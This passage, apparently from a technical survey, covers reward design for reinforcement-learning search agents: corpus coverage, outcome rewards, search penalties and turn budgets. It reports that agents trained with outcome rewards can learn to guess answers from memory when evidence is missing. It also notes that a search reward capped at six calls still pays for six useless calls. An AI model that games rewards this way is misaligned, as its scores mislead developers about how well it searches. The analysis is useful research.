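An outcome reward can also teach guessing if the documents an agent needs are missing. Zhao and colleagues checked the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later agents use. It lacked 295,331 of the documents that support the answers in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had supporting evidence the agent could not retrieve.

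An agent trained on an outcome reward still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. On 831 of them, every attempt was right, so GRPO made no update. The other 866 had both right and wrong answers, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the updates from these questions largely reinforced correct guesses from memory. A search-count penalty could make this worse, because it would also produce updates on the 831 questions, favouring the attempts with the fewest searches.

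Adding the missing documents to the training corpus raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points on the same tests. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the affected questions from training, the accuracy difference between the two corpora was about one point or less. They conclude that corpus coverage mattered more than whether training used an outcome reward or one of three methods that assign credit to individual steps.

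The outcome reward had the highest average in three of five combinations of model and tool-call format. But its lead over the worst method ranged from less than 5 points to nearly 16, so coverage does not always matter more than reward design. None of the four methods had an explicit search penalty, so the study doesn't show whether adding one to an outcome reward would help.

One of them, GiGPO, favors short trajectories because it discounts the final reward more for steps further from the end. In the main setting, the GiGPO agent made slightly fewer searches than the outcome-only agent (1.62 against 1.72) and was 2.3 points less accurate. A developer can therefore introduce pressure to search less without adding a penalty.

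### Short questions and long investigations

SearchArt's curve gives a correct answer to the perfume question after two turns a turn reward of −0.96, and stretching the attempt to 20 turns would raise this to 1. The curve makes more sense on BrowseComp, where stopping after two turns usually means giving up.

For short factual questions, R1-Searcher's first stage is useful if the model won't search at all. Once the model searches, an outcome reward with a low limit on searches may be enough if a few extra searches are acceptable. Zhao and colleagues found that multi-hop questions almost never need more than eight searches. Raising the limit from 4 to 32 in both training and testing lowered the scores of three of their four methods by about 5%. If the agent still makes many unnecessary searches, a penalty on the excess could reduce them.

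Rewarding persistence makes more sense for long investigations. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) compares three ways of training agents on seven benchmarks and finds that the agents that made more tool calls were more accurate. Harder web tasks such as GAIA required more calls, while the benefit levelled off sooner on multi-hop questions. Part of this link may exist because training improves other skills as it increases tool use. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning alone does not overcome a model's initial habit of shallow searching.

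For agents that write research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a search reward of $\min(N/6, 1)$, where $N$ is the number of valid tool calls. This gives the agent no incentive to pad beyond six calls, but six useless calls still earn the full search reward. Nong and colleagues' condition on the answer would prevent this, provided the agent has enough context to finish.

An agent that handles both kinds of task needs a target that depends on the question, because 20 turns may be too few for one question and ten times too many for another. CARE-PO sets its budgets this way, and a developer could scale SearchArt's curve to such a budget instead of to a fixed maximum of 100 turns.
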